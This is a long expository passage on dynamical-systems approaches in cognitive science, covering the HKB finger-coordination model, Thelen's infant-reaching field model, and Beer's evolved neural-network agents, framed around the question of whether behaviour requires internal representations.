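In 1993 Brooks and his colleagues began a more ambitious test of his approach by building Cog, a humanoid robot with a head, arms and a torso. They had not yet published any results when Gat wrote his survey in the late 1990s. Cog later learned to reach towards things it was looking at, and could find faces and turn a crank. But work on it had ended by the early 2000s, and it never demonstrated the abilities Kirsh had asked about, such as taking advice or weighing competing desires.

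The approach did better commercially. Brooks founded iRobot in 1990 with Helen Greiner and Colin Angle, who had built Genghis, and in 2002 the company began selling the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. Early Roombas had no map. They moved in spirals, followed walls and changed direction when they bumped into something, covering most of a floor by crossing it many times. In 2015 iRobot introduced a model that used a camera to build a map and cleaned in rows. A robot could be useful without a map, but once cameras and processors were cheap, a map saved enough repeated driving to be worth adding.

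Mobile robots now commonly combine the two approaches. Nav2, a widely used navigation package for the robot software framework ROS 2, has a planner that finds a route on a stored map, a controller that turns the route into motor commands many times a second, and a component that decides when to replan or try a recovery manoeuvre. An optional safety component uses sensor data directly, without the map, to slow or stop the robot when something is too close, much as Allen's lowest layer did. Some learned controllers also pair a slow part with a fast one.

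The fast control layer has changed since the 1990s, however. Gat accepted that a controller could in principle contain a planner, but found that nobody could build one fast enough for realistic surroundings. Some of Nav2's controllers now simulate many possible short movements at each step and carry out the start of the best one, so even the layer closest to the motors predicts what will happen before it acts.

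## Coordinated movement and infant reaching explained as self-organisation

Brooks's robots are mainly relevant to whether engineers should build models into machines. During the same years, psychologists were debating whether explaining human behaviour requires stored plans or concepts. Those who favoured dynamical explanations based much of their case on studies of adults wagging their fingers and babies reaching for toys.

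The usual explanation of a skilled movement was a motor program, a set of instructions that the brain stores during practice and runs when needed. Fuchs and Kelso (2009), in *Movement Coordination*, object that people who have learned to write with a hand can write legibly with a foot straight away, although the foot uses different muscles and joints. This is a good argument against a program that lists commands for particular muscles, but if anything it suggests that people store letter shapes that any limb could trace.

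### Two fingers and a metronome

The psychologist Scott Kelso began publishing the finger experiments in 1981. A participant wags both index fingers from side to side in time with a metronome. In the in-phase pattern, the fingers move inwards together and then outwards together. In the anti-phase pattern, both go left and then both go right, like a pair of windscreen wipers. The metronome then speeds up. In one well-known version, it goes from 1.25 to 3.5 cycles a second in steps of 0.25.

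People who start in anti-phase switch to in-phase at some critical rate, without being told to. People who start in-phase stay there at every speed. If the metronome slows after a switch, the fingers remain in-phase, even at speeds where anti-phase was comfortable earlier. Physicists call this dependence on history hysteresis.

Kelso worked out a mathematical account with the physicists Hermann Haken, who had founded a general theory of self-organising systems, and Herbert Bunz. Haken, Kelso and Bunz (1985), in *A Theoretical Model of Phase Transitions in Human Hand Movements*, liken the switch to an animal's change of gait. Their model, usually shortened to HKB, has one state variable, the relative phase φ. This is how far one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle, so φ is 0 for in-phase and π (half a cycle) for anti-phase. The equation is

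dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

where a and b are positive numbers that describe the coupling between the fingers. The first term always pushes φ towards 0. The second pushes it towards 0 or π, whichever is nearer. Near anti-phase the two terms therefore work against each other, and the stronger one determines whether the pattern survives.

To find out which is stronger, suppose something knocks the fingers slightly out of anti-phase, so that φ = π + ε, where ε is small. Then sin φ is about −ε and sin 2φ is about 2ε, and the equation becomes

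dε/dt ≈ (a − 4b)ε

The error shrinks if 4b is larger than a, so anti-phase is an attractor only while b/a exceeds 1/4. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the error shrinks at a rate of 1, and a 10-degree error falls to about 3.7 degrees after one unit of time. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, the error grows at a rate of 0.2, reaching about 12 degrees in the same time, and keeps growing until the fingers are in-phase. The same calculation around φ = 0 gives a growth rate of −(a + 4b), which is always negative, so in-phase is stable at every speed.

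The model reproduces the experiment if b/a falls as the metronome speeds up. Fuchs and Kelso show why it might, by deriving the equation from two coupled oscillators, one for each finger. They get a = −α − 2βr² and b = βr²/2, where r is proportional to the size of the finger movements and α and β are constants. With the values they use in a simulation, α = −0.2 and β = 0.2, b/a is 0.375 when r² is 0.3 but only about 0.17 when r² is 0.2. People make smaller movements as they go faster, so the ratio drops below 1/4 without any part of the system having to monitor the speed and decide to switch.

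### The wobble before the switch

Haken and his colleagues designed the equation to produce the switch, so reproducing it is weak evidence for the HKB model. Better evidence comes from the model's prediction that anti-phase movement must deteriorate before the switch, because the pull back towards anti-phase weakens gradually. It need not deteriorate if the fingers switch like an automatic gearbox, which changes gear when the engine reaches a set speed and runs perfectly well in the old gear until then.

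If a is again 1 and b falls from 0.5 to 0.3, anti-phase is still stable, but 4b − a drops from 1 to 0.2. The fingers then take five times as long to recover from a push, an effect called critical slowing down. The small random disturbances present in any movement also move the fingers further from anti-phase. If the strength of these disturbances stays the same, the typical deviation is proportional to 1/√(4b − a), so it becomes a little over twice as large. A big enough random disturbance can then tip the fingers into in-phase before b reaches 0.25.

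Kelso, John Scholz and Gregor Schöner found all three effects in the second half of the 1980s. As the metronome approached the critical rate, relative phase became more variable and a finger took longer to return to the pattern after a brief push. Some switches came early, as the model allows. Fuchs and Kelso describe the agreement as "remarkable". Kelso is not a neutral judge, but these quantitative predictions could have failed, and there is no reason to expect the effects from a motor program that simply swaps one pattern for another.

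A further test used limbs of different kinds, such as an arm and a leg, which swing at different natural rates. This difference adds a constant, δω, to the right-hand side of the equation. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and δω = 0.2, the stable in-phase pattern shifts about 4 degrees from 0 and the stable anti-phase pattern about 11 degrees from π. Experiments found shifts of this kind. If δω is large enough, no stable pattern remains, but the phase still slows down as it passes the places where the attractors used to be. Santos, Barandiaran and colleagues explain in *Sensorimotor Coordination and Metastability in a Situated HKB Model* that researchers call this lingering metastability and have looked for it in brain recordings.

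The pattern also appears between people. In 1990 Richard Schmidt, Claudia Carello and Michael Turvey asked pairs of seated people to swing their lower legs while watching each other. As the pace increased, the pairs tended to switch from anti-phase to in-phase swinging, as one person's fingers do. No single motor program could have controlled both legs, since they belonged to different people.

Critics have asked what is being coordinated. Haken, Kelso and Bunz described the in-phase pattern as matching muscles in the two hands activating at the same time. In 2001 Franz Mechsner and his colleagues asked people to wag their fingers with one palm up and the other down, so that mirror-image movement no longer used matching muscles. They still drifted into mirror-image movement, which suggests that the preference lies largely in how people perceive the movement. Other experiments have found that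 the muscles matter too. The equation fits either way, because φ can describe positions in space or phases of muscle activity, so we cannot tell from a good fit what the coupling consists of.

The philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver argued in 2011 that the equation compactly describes the switch but does not explain it, since a and b do not correspond to any known parts or activities of the nervous system. Aguilera, Bedia and colleagues, who used a version of the equation to control a simulated robot in *The situated HKB model* (2013), agree that the original was never meant to be a mechanism that generates behaviour. Kaplan and Craver's criticism seems too strong. An equation that correctly predicts slow recovery and early switches partly explains why the fingers change pattern when they do, even though it does not identify the nerves responsible.

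The task is the more serious limit for the dispute over internal models. Finger wagging, like walking for Genghis, makes nearly all the relevant information available at every moment, because people can feel where their fingers are and hear the metronome. They need to remember only the instruction to start in anti-phase, which is a starting condition in the model. Practice also has lasting effects. In *Evolution of Behavioral Attractors With Learning*, Zanone and Kelso (1992) had adults practise a pattern a quarter of a cycle out of phase for several days, until it became stable in its own right. They describe this as a change in the set of attractors. Something in the learners must have stored that change between sessions, whatever one calls it.

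### Thelen's babies

Esther Thelen, a developmental psychologist, applied the same approach to infants. A newborn held upright with its feet on a table makes stepping movements. These usually disappear within a couple of months and return when the child is nearly ready to walk. The standard explanation was that the maturing brain suppresses a primitive reflex and later takes control of the legs.

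Thelen noticed that babies who no longer step when upright still kick in much the same pattern when lying on their backs. They had also gained a lot of fat, and faster than muscle. In 1984 she and her colleagues added small weights to the legs of four-week-olds, who then stepped less. Babies of the same age stepped more when held chest-deep in warm water, which made their legs lighter. In later work, seven-month-olds who did not step by themselves made alternating steps when Thelen held them over a moving treadmill. These experiments make it hard to believe that a timetable in the brain alone determines when stepping disappears, although they don't rule out changes in the brain.

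Thelen and the psychologist Linda Smith built a general account of development from such cases. Their *Dynamic Systems Theories* compares development to a mountain stream, whose ripples and whirlpools depend on the slope, the rocks and the flow of the water, without any plan for the pattern. They hold that a new skill likewise appears when muscle strength, body weight, motivation, the surroundings and the nervous system together make it stable, and that no single component contains the skill in advance. The components also change at different speeds, so a reach that takes a second can affect the next one, and thousands of reaches can affect development over months.

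Spencer, Clearfield and colleagues (2006), in *Moving Toward a Grand Theory of Development*, trace how Thelen went from stepping to reaching and then to cognition. The move to cognition was the ambitious one because few psychologists thought that kicking depended on concepts, whereas the standard account of the task she chose next relied on them.

### The toy at B

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget described the A-not-B error in infants. An experimenter hides a toy at place A while the baby watches, and the baby finds it. After a few repetitions, the experimenter hides the toy at place B, a little to one side, again in full view. Babies of about eight to ten months often still reach to A, but by about twelve months most reach to B.

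Piaget concluded that younger babies do not yet think of an object as existing independently of what they do to it. In his view, the toy is to them something they get by reaching to A. The error mattered to him because it seemed to reveal a stage in the growth of the object concept.

The error depends on small details of the task, which Piaget's account gives no particular reason to expect. In the 1980s, Adele Diamond tested 25 infants every two weeks and varied the delay between hiding the toy and letting the baby reach. With no delay, babies rarely made the error. The delay needed to produce it rose by about two seconds a month, from under two seconds at seven and a half months to over ten seconds at twelve months. Smith, Thelen, Robert Titzer and Dewey McLin showed in 1999 that babies make the error even if there is no toy. The experimenter picked up one of two identical lids, waved it,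 put it back and, after a short delay, pushed the box holding the lids within reach. After several turns at A, babies who had just watched the lid move at B still reached to A. Since nothing was hidden, the babies' beliefs about hidden objects can't explain this error.

### The field model

Thelen, Schöner and colleagues (2001), in *The dynamics of embodiment*, set out to explain the error and its dependence on context without an object concept. Their model treats the decision to reach as a field, which is a row of possible reaching directions, each with a level of activation that rises and falls. The baby reaches in the direction whose activation wins. Simplified, the rule for the activation u at each direction is

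τ du/dt = −u + task + cue + memory + interaction

The −u term makes activation fade when nothing supports it, and τ sets how slowly it fades. The other four terms drive the field.

| Term | Source | Behaviour over time |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The box and lids in front of the baby | Constant, and equal at A and B if the lids look alike |
| Cue | The experimenter hiding a toy or waving a lid | Strong for a few seconds, then gone |
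| Memory | Traces left by the baby's own earlier reaches | Builds up with each reach to A and fades slowly |
| Interaction | Other directions in the field | Neighbours strengthen each other and distant directions suppress each other |

An example with made-up numbers shows how delay produces the error. It omits the interaction term, and also the task term, which is the same on both sides. Earlier reaches have left a steady memory input of 0.2 at A. The cue at B raises activation there to 1, and when the cue ends this fades with τ = 2 seconds. After one second, activation at B is 0.61, so the baby reaches correctly. After three seconds it is 0.22, only just ahead of A, and after five seconds it is 0.08, so the baby reaches to A. If the baby had reached to A less often and the memory input were only 0.1, B would stay ahead for about 4.6 seconds instead of 3.2.

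The model accounts for age through the interaction between neighbouring directions. When they strengthen each other enough, a peak of activation at B can sustain itself after the cue has ended, and the baby reaches correctly even after a long delay. The change from a peak that fades to one that sustains itself is a bifurcation. Thelen and her colleagues represented older infants by adjusting the parameter that controls this change, so the model describes the difference between eight and twelve months but doesn't explain how it comes about.

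### Posture and heavy arms

If the memory term records reaches and not facts about toys, it should depend on the state of the body during those reaches. Smith and her colleagues had babies sit on a parent's lap for the A trials and then stand on the lap for the first B trial. Babies of eight and ten months, who normally make the error, reached correctly, much as twelve-month-olds do. Thelen and Smith's group got a similar result with small wrist weights. Babies who reached to A with weighted arms and then to B with unweighted arms, or the other way round, mostly avoided the error. On the dynamical account, a trace left by one kind of reach contributes less to planning a different kind.

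These are the most striking results in the programme, because neither Piaget's theory nor a simple theory of forgetting explains why the weight of a baby's arm should matter. They support the equation less directly, because its field covers only the direction of the reach, so a modeller has to represent a change of posture or arm weight by reducing the memory input. Another possible explanation is that any habit is weaker in a changed setting, which would not require a memory of movements in particular.

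The model also implied that if the error comes from a build-up of similar reaches, younger babies, whose reaching is still erratic, should make it less often. On Piaget's account, the youngest babies should do worst. Melissa Clearfield and her colleagues reported in 2006 that five-month-olds reached correctly to B and that the error appeared over the following months, as their reaching became steadier.

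The evidence on repetition is less consistent. Henry Wellman and his colleagues reviewed many experiments in 1986 and found that the number of A trials made no reliable difference, which would count against the model. Stuart Marcovitch and Philip Zelazo analysed a larger set of studies in 1999 with a different statistical method and found that more A trials did produce more errors.

### Weak memory or a misunderstood lesson

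Diamond attributes the error to the difficulty of holding the new location in working memory and suppressing a reach that has just been rewarded. Both abilities depend on the prefrontal cortex, which is still developing at this age. Monkeys with damage to part of that region make the same error after delays of a few seconds. Some babies look at B while reaching to A, which suggests trouble suppressing the old reach as well as remembering the new location. In Yuko Munakata's 1998 neural network model, a short-lived active memory of the latest hiding place similarly competes with slower changes in connections that favour A.

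Diamond's and Munakata's accounts are closer to the field model than the debate around it suggests. In all three, a fading trace of the latest event competes with a lasting effect of earlier reaches. The two memory accounts can also explain the experiment with the lids, since a baby can forget which lid moved as easily as where a toy went. They fit the wrist-weight results less easily. Memory theorists can point to a 1998 study by Ayesha Ahmed and Ted Ruffman, in which babies who made the error when reaching looked longer, as if surprised, when a toy turned up in the wrong place, after delays long enough to cause the error. Thelen's side replies that looking involves no history of reaching to A. That is fair, but the babies must still have kept some information about where the toy went.

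In 2008 József Topál, György Gergely and their colleagues proposed a social explanation. While hiding the toy, their experimenter either made eye contact with ten-month-olds and talked to them, gave no such signals, or stayed out of sight. Babies made the error much more often when the experimenter addressed them. Topál and his colleagues inferred that these babies took the A trials as a lesson, something like "this is where such toys belong", and kept applying it.

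John Spencer, Evelina Dineva and Smith answered in 2009 with simulations of the field model in which social signals drew the baby's attention away from the hiding place, weakening the cue. The simulations reproduced the pattern of errors without any assumption about teaching. However, the model is flexible enough that a weaker cue can produce almost any increase in errors. Measuring where babies look during the hiding, before they reach, would be a fairer test than fitting the cue to the errors. Later work has mostly added detail without showing which theory is right. In 2018, Leigha MacNeill and her colleagues followed babies month by month from five to ten months and related the timing of their improvement to changes in the brain's electrical activity. Diamond would expect that result, but so would anyone who thinks that the interaction in a neural field strengthens with age.

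### Is the memory term a representation?

Smith (2005) defends the embodiment hypothesis that intelligence emerges from an organism's interaction with its environment through sensing and moving. The field model is often presented as an example, in which knowing where to reach happens in the act of reaching. Yet two of the model's terms, the memory input and the activation at B after the cue ends, carry information about past events.

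The activation at B is the easier case, because it fits the definition of a representation used for the map robot's floor plan. An event at a particular place caused it, it guides a reach to that place after the event has finished, and it can be wrong if somebody moves the toy while the baby looks away. Alfred's stored distance similarly stood for a wall that the sonar no longer detected. Schöner and Spencer have since described self-sustaining peaks as representational states, and Schöner's group has used fields of this kind to control robots that reach for objects.

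The memory input is harder to classify. It covaries with where the baby has reached before, and it affects the next reach. A path worn across a lawn also covaries with where people have walked and makes the next person more likely to walk there, but nobody needs to say that the path represents earlier walkers. The trace at A works in much the same way. It adds to the activation at A whether or not the earlier reaches found anything, and no other process in the model uses it as a record of the past. But babies may carry such traces because places where they have reached successfully are usually good places to try again. If that is why the mechanism exists, the trace represents A as a good place to reach, and the A-not-B error occurs when that is no longer true.

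The model as written does not settle which description is right, because its predictions are the same either way. But it gives a good reason to drop one representation, the immature object concept, from the explanation of the error. The baby in the model has no list of objects or description of the room, and it does not predict what will happen if it lifts a lid. It does need some stored trace of where the experimenter's hand has just been to reach correctly to B after the cue has ended.

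## Agent and environment as coupled dynamical systems

The field model of the A-not-B error describes only the baby. The box, the lids and the experimenter are inputs, and the baby's reach has no effect on them. In most behaviour, though, each movement changes what the agent senses next. In *A dynamical systems perspective on agent-environment interaction* (1995), Randall Beer, a computer scientist who had earlier simulated insects, treats an agent and its environment as two coupled dynamical systems that are, in general, jointly responsible for what the agent does.

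Write x for the state of the agent and e for the state of its environment. In outline, the framework has two rules:

dx/dt = A(x, S(e))

de/dt = E(e, M(x))

A is the rule for how the agent changes, and E is the rule for how the environment changes. Two couplings connect them: sensing (S) turns the state of the environment into an input to the agent, and acting (M) turns the state of the agent into an effect on the environment. Wheeler (1993) formally defines coupling in *Explaining the Behaviour of Springs, Pendulums, and Cognizers*, while discussing the governor of a steam engine. Two systems are coupled when some parameters of each are, or depend on, state variables of the other.

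Together the two rules make one larger dynamical system, and the agent's behaviour is part of that system's trajectory. Beer also defines adaptive fit in terms of this trajectory, so that an agent fits its environment if the trajectory satisfies a given constraint. For an animal the obvious constraint is staying alive, and for a simulated agent the experimenter chooses one.

### An oscillation that neither side produces alone

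The smallest useful example has one variable on each side. An agent moves along a line towards an object. The environment's state, e, is the object's offset from the agent, and the agent's state, x, is its speed:

de/dt = −x

τ dx/dt = −x + ke

In the first equation, the offset shrinks at the agent's speed. In the second, ke is the speed the agent would settle at if the offset never changed, and τ is how long the agent takes to get most of the way to that speed. Suppose τ = 1 and the agent starts at rest with an offset of 1.

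| Time | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset, k = 0.2 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Offset, k = 1 | 1 | 0.15 | −0.15 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Speed, k = 1, offset held at 1 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With k = 0.2 the agent approaches smoothly and never passes the object. With k = 1 it overshoots, comes back and overshoots slightly again, and the swings die away. In the last row somebody moves the object so that it always stays one unit ahead of the agent. The agent then speeds up to 1 and stays at that speed. With the object held one unit ahead, the agent doesn't oscillate for any value of k and τ. The environment can't oscillate alone either, because the offset changes at a steady rate when the agent's speed is fixed.

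Combining the equations gives τ d²e/dt² + de/dt + ke = 0, which also describes a weight on a spring with friction. The solution oscillates when 4kτ is greater than 1. Both k and τ belong to the agent, but the condition also depends on the environment, whose equation contains an implicit factor of 1, the distance covered per unit of speed. On a slippery floor where the wheels carry the agent only a fifth as far, the condition becomes 0.2 × 4kτ > 1, and the agent with k = 1 approaches smoothly.

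Fit likewise depends on both the agent and its environment. Suppose the object is falling and the agent must be within 0.2 of it when it lands. If it lands at time 4, the agent with k = 1 succeeds and the agent with k = 0.2 fails. If it lands at time 8, both succeed.

Engineers have long known that feedback loops can overshoot. Nobody could find the oscillation in this example by studying the agent alone, however thoroughly. But an explanation of the oscillation still has to mention k and τ, which are properties of the agent, so what is inside the agent still matters.

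The modeller also decides where the agent ends and the environment begins. The offset e depends as much on the agent's body as on the object. Weinstein (2025), in *G-systems and 4E Cognitive Science*, points out that control theory and reinforcement learning use essentially this model too, and that its "external" states depend heavily on the agent's body. If the agent gains a joint, the modeller has to define a new set of external states, and the model provides no rule for deriving it from the old set.

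### Networks that evolve to fit a score

Beer wanted controllers that did not commit him in advance to a particular strategy. He used continuous-time recurrent neural networks, or CTRNNs. "Recurrent" means that the connections can form loops. Each neuron i has a state yᵢ that changes according to

τᵢ dyᵢ/dt = −yᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ σ(yⱼ + θⱼ) + Iᵢ

The first term makes the state fade, and the time constant τᵢ sets how quickly, as in the one-variable agent. The sum adds up the outputs of the neurons connected to neuron i, which may include neuron i itself, each multiplied by the strength wⱼᵢ of its connection. Positive strengths excite neuron i and negative strengths inhibit it. Iᵢ is the input from a sensor. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns a state into an output between 0 and 1, and the bias θⱼ sets how easily neuron j switches on. For example, σ(0) = 0.5, σ(4) ≈ 0.98 and σ(−4) ≈ 0.02.

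Even one such neuron can store information. If it excites itself with strength 8 and has a bias of −4, it has two attractors, at about 0.17 and 7.83. An input of 6 that lasts a few time constants moves it from the lower attractor to the upper one, and it stays there after the input ends. The self-sustaining peak in the infant model works on the same principle.

The experimenter doesn't choose the strengths, biases and time constants. A genetic algorithm, a search procedure modelled on natural selection, finds them. Gallagher and Beer (1999), in *Evolution and Analysis of Dynamical Neural Networks for Agents*, used one for an agent that moves along a floor to catch falling squares:

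1. The program creates 100 random networks. It writes each one as a string of 376 bits, four for each of 94 parameters.
2. Each network controls the agent in six trials, with squares falling at six different distances to one side. Its error is the average squared distance between agent and square at the moment of landing.
3. Networks with smaller errors leave more copies in the next generation, and the program changes about one bit in a hundred at random.
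4. The process repeats. Gallagher and Beer stopped after 143 generations, because each run already took about five days.

The experimenter still chooses the body, the sensors, the wiring diagram and the scoring rule, but not the strategy. These agents are therefore useful for testing whether a task requires internal representations. If it does, representations should appear in the successful networks even though the experimenter did not design them in.

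### Walking with and without a sensor

Beer first applied his framework to a simulated walking agent. A small network raises and lowers the foot and swings the leg, and a sensor measures the leg's angle. Beer and John Gallagher had evolved such controllers under three conditions.

| Angle sensor during evolution | Controller that evolved | If the sensor stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Always available | Has no rhythm of its own, and steps only through the loop of leg and sensor | Stops stepping |
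| Never available | Produces the stepping rhythm itself | Makes no difference |
| Available only some of the time | Has its own rhythm, which the sensor adjusts | Continues, though less well |

The first kind behaves like the agent with one variable. If the leg stays at a fixed angle, the network stops oscillating, so the rhythm comes from the network and the leg together. As the leg swings backward, the changing sensor reading moves the network from an attractor for pushing to one for lifting and swinging forward, and the forward swing returns the network to the pushing attractor.

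The second kind of controller has a network that oscillates without any sensing, so it can produce its rhythm alone, whereas the first produces its rhythm only together with the environment. Whether an agent produces a feature of its behaviour alone or only together with its environment therefore has to be settled case by case. In these experiments, the answer depended on which sensors the agent could rely on while it evolved.

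Gallagher and Beer later combined walking with vision. Their one-legged agent had to walk to where a falling square would land. On random trials, the three best agents typically missed by about three to six units, with squares ten units wide. While nothing was in view, the best agent swung its leg with the foot raised. If a square crossed one of the outer sensors on its left, for example, the signal switched off an interneuron (a neuron between the sensors and the motors) that had been keeping the foot up. Because this interneuron's activity was in time with the leg's swing, the foot came down only during a swing to the left, so each step moved the agent toward the square. A signal from the central sensor stopped the stepping. The agent sometimes paused between steps because evolution had left most of the intermediate sensors effectively unconnected, and the square had to fall further before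 it crossed a working one.

### Circles and diamonds

*The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (Beer, 2003) describes the most thoroughly analysed of these agents, a round one that moves left and right while a single object falls towards it. It should catch circles and avoid diamonds. Its eye has seven rays that measure distance, and its network has seven sensory neurons, five interneurons and two motor neurons. Its score depended on its distance from the object at landing, which had to be small for circles and large for diamonds.

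Seven of the fourteen evolutionary runs produced agents that scored above 90 per cent. The best agent scored 99.83 per cent on the 24 trials that the algorithm used and 97.08 per cent on 10,000 random trials. This agent first moves under the object, whether it is a circle or a diamond, and then scans back and forth beneath it. Under a circle the scans get smaller until the agent stops, and under a diamond the agent makes a large movement away.

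The agent distinguishes circles from diamonds almost entirely by width. The circle is 30 units wide and the diamond about 42, and the agent treats objects of any shape as circles up to a width of about 33. In *Anatomy of a Martian Iguana*, Fitzpatrick evolved agents for the same task and found that every one of them used width, although Beer had speculated that they might distinguish smooth from pointed. Fitzpatrick also tried to evolve an agent for circles and diamonds of equal width, with only limited success.

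Beer analysed his agent at three levels. At the first, he treated the object, body and network as a single system with 16 variables. He plotted each trial as a curve showing the object's height, its sideways offset and the output of one interneuron. Trials starting on the left form one bundle of curves and those starting on the right form another, and the bundles wind around each other as the agent scans. With circles, the bundles cross three times and then merge at the midline, meaning the agent catches the circle. The wider the object, the earlier the bundles cross, so they don't merge at the end and the agent moves away.

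This picture explained why the agent often caught objects about 40 units wide, even though they were nearly as wide as the diamonds it avoided. At that width, the bundles merged at their third crossing. Beer reasoned that with still wider objects, the bundles should merge at the second crossing and then at the first. He tested diamonds up to 100 units wide, far wider than any the agent had met during evolution, and found two more ranges of mistaken catches, one from about 48 to 55 units and another starting at about 59.

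At the second level, Beer separated the agent from its environment to find out why the bundles have this shape. He held the object still at each point in the agent's field of view and calculated the agent's speed once the network had settled, as in the last row of the earlier table. The resulting map has regions where the agent would end up moving towards the object, regions where it would end up moving away, and a central region where it would stop. In a real trial the object keeps moving and the network lags behind the map, so the agent overshoots the midline, enters a region that sends it back, and overshoots again. The scans are therefore a more complex form of the oscillation in the two-variable example. When Beer shortened the time constants of the interneurons, which removes the lag, performance dropped sharply.

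A circle eventually ends up in the central region when the agent has too little momentum left to carry it out. A diamond crosses more of the rays at any given height, so the regions that drive the agent away are larger and higher, and they push it away before the diamond reaches the central region.

At the third level, Beer traced the map to particular neurons. The central region exists because inhibition of the interneurons outweighs excitation when the middle five rays, or all seven, hit the object. Interneuron 9 drives the scans in one direction, and interneuron 12 cuts the last of those scans short by inhibiting interneuron 9. Beer predicted that removing this connection just as a circle entered the central region would make the agent overshoot and avoid the circle, and it did.

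Beer also changed the object from one shape to the other partway through its fall. His agent seemed to commit and then become undecided again several times, and was firmly committed only when its final movement was nearly complete. He concluded that it makes little sense to say the agent decided before it acted. In Fitzpatrick's best agent, by contrast, the object's shape mattered during one limited period and had no effect afterwards. So the drawn-out decision was a feature of Beer's agent, not of the task or the type of network.

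Beer's analyses are detailed enough to make predictions that came true, and they never refer to representations. He found no neuron that detects circles or corners, and no combination of interneurons that stands for width. He thought the interneurons' activity mattered because of how it shaped the agent's movement and its response to later input. When the agent caught a diamond, he preferred to say that agent and object had fallen out of step, as when a juggler mistimes a throw, rather than that the agent had misrepresented the diamond as a circle.

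Fitzpatrick's results show how hard it can be to say what counts as a representation. The activity of every interneuron in his agent correlated with the object's width, but a small push to either of two interneurons during the short sensitive period made the agent treat a diamond as a circle. One could reasonably call the states of those two neurons a representation of the shape, but the agent doesn't need one, because the object is in view the whole time. Most of the later difference between the two neural records was an effect of the agent's distance from the object. Once the agent had moved away, its position was enough to keep it moving away.

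### Moving to a place out of sight

Beer accepted that his task was not very "representation-hungry". The philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio used this term for tasks in which an agent must act on something its senses don't currently provide, such as an absent object. Gallagher and Beer had already evolved agents for a simple task of this kind. An agent watched a square begin to fall, but once the agent moved faster than a very low speed, all its sensors switched off for the rest of the trial. It had to travel blind to the right place and stop there.

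Two of the three runs produced fairly successful agents. On random trials, these agents typically missed by about 12 and 15 units, roughly four times as far as the better of the sighted walking agents. Both waited, watched, and then made a single movement that slowed to a stop near the right spot. One had in effect memorised a few positions and couldn't move to places in between, while the other could reach positions across most of the range.

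When such an agent sets off, something in its network must differ depending on where the square is, and that difference determines where the agent stops. If somebody moved the square after the sensors had gone dead, the agent would go to the wrong place. The difference in the network therefore meets the definition of a representation used here for the map robot's floor plan, even though nobody designed it and it may not be located in a single neuron. It is not a world model, because the square falls straight down and the agent needs only its starting position. Gallagher and Beer left open how the network stored the position, and noted that squares falling diagonally would require more sophisticated prediction.

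### Measuring representation

With a hand-built robot such as Allen, a reader can look up what each register is for. An evolved network has no such documentation, so researchers have looked for a measure. Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, propose one based on information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. Their measure, R, is the information that an agent's internal states M share with the state of the world E, given the current sensor readings S. An equivalent way of writing it is

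R = H(E | S) − H(E | S, M)

where H(E | S) is the uncertainty about the world that remains for somebody who knows the sensor readings, and H(E | S, M) is what remains for somebody who also knows the internal states.

Suppose a block is equally likely to be moving left or right and the current sensor readings are the same in both cases, which leaves one bit of uncertainty. If a neuron's state reliably differs according to which way the block was moving a moment ago, R is 1. If its state matches the direction only 90 per cent of the time, R is about 0.53. A camera that stores exactly what its sensor currently receives scores 0, and so does the agent with one variable in the earlier example, because its sensor already gives the whole state of its world. R therefore excludes covariation that only duplicates the current sensor readings.

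To see whether representation in this sense evolves, Marstaller and colleagues changed Beer's task. Blocks two or four units wide fell diagonally through a grid, and the agent had to catch the small ones and avoid the large ones. It had four sensors with a gap in the middle, so most sensor patterns were ambiguous, and it had to compare at least two moments to tell which way a block was moving. The team evolved neural networks and what they called Markov brains, which consisted of small logic gates whose wiring could evolve, with 200 runs of 10,000 generations for each kind.

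R rose with performance in both the Markov brains and the neural networks. The Markov brains did better. Eighteen of their 200 runs ended with a perfect score, while the best neural network got 77 of 80 cases right. As the Markov brains improved, their movements depended less on the latest sensor readings and more on internal states. Those states carried the most information about the world two steps earlier, which is roughly the time needed to detect a block's direction. The information was often spread over several units.

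This is good evidence that evolution will produce stored information about the world when a task requires it, but R is a limited measure of representation because it ignores what the agent does with that information. A unit that remembered the block's direction but had no influence on the motors would still add to R. Marstaller and colleagues try to fill this gap by showing that R correlates with success. The correlation was 0.55 across the final Markov brains, but slightly negative and not statistically significant across the final neural networks. They suggest that neural networks form memories less easily. Rounding may also have contributed, since the team reduced each neuron's graded state to 0 or 1 before calculating R, and their argument that rounding does no harm strictly applies only to fine rounding.

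A follow-up, *The structure of evolved representations across different substrates for artificial intelligence* (2018), found that Markov brains keep information about the world in a few units, whereas recurrent neural networks spread it across nearly all of them. Someone searching for a neuron that represents the block's size might therefore find one in a Markov brain but not in a recurrent network, though both do the task. This makes Beer's failure to find a circle detector weaker evidence against representation.

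Beer himself took up information theory with Paul Williams, and in 2015 they published an informational and a dynamical analysis of the same evolved agent. Two objects fell one after the other, and the agent had to compare their sizes to decide whether to catch the second. In the informational analysis, Beer and Williams followed information about each size through the network until the two combined in the decision. In the dynamical analysis, they traced how the first object left the network in a state from which the second would push it towards catching or avoiding.

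The two accounts are compatible. An informational quantity depends on how probable each state is, so it describes a whole set of possible trials, while the equations generate each trial. Anyone with the equations and the range of objects can calculate the information, but can't derive the equations from the information alone, because it summarises what the dynamics achieve and leaves out how. A single agent can therefore be explained both in terms of stored sizes and in terms of trajectories, which makes the explanatory question somewhat less contentious. This doesn't settle when stored information counts as a representation, which is the central question of Beer's talk *Information and Dynamics in Brain-Body-Environment Systems*.

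### Fourteen neurons

One objection is that all these agents are tiny. Beer's has 14 neurons and a world containing one object. When asked about the brain as a dynamical system, the philosopher Patricia Churchland replied, "It's obviously true, but so what?", and wanted to know what research programme followed from it. Beer offered his agent as part of an answer, so it is fair to ask whether the programme extends to anything larger.

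The method of analysis may not scale to larger networks. Beer writes that even his 16 variables are impossible to visualise fully, and he relied on three that gave a clear picture. Fitzpatrick found it extremely hard to trace what caused the early differences in a network with five interneurons. Beer argues that a few well-chosen variables may be enough because an agent visits only a small part of its possible states. That worked for one agent, but whether it works for a network of thousands of neurons is an open question.

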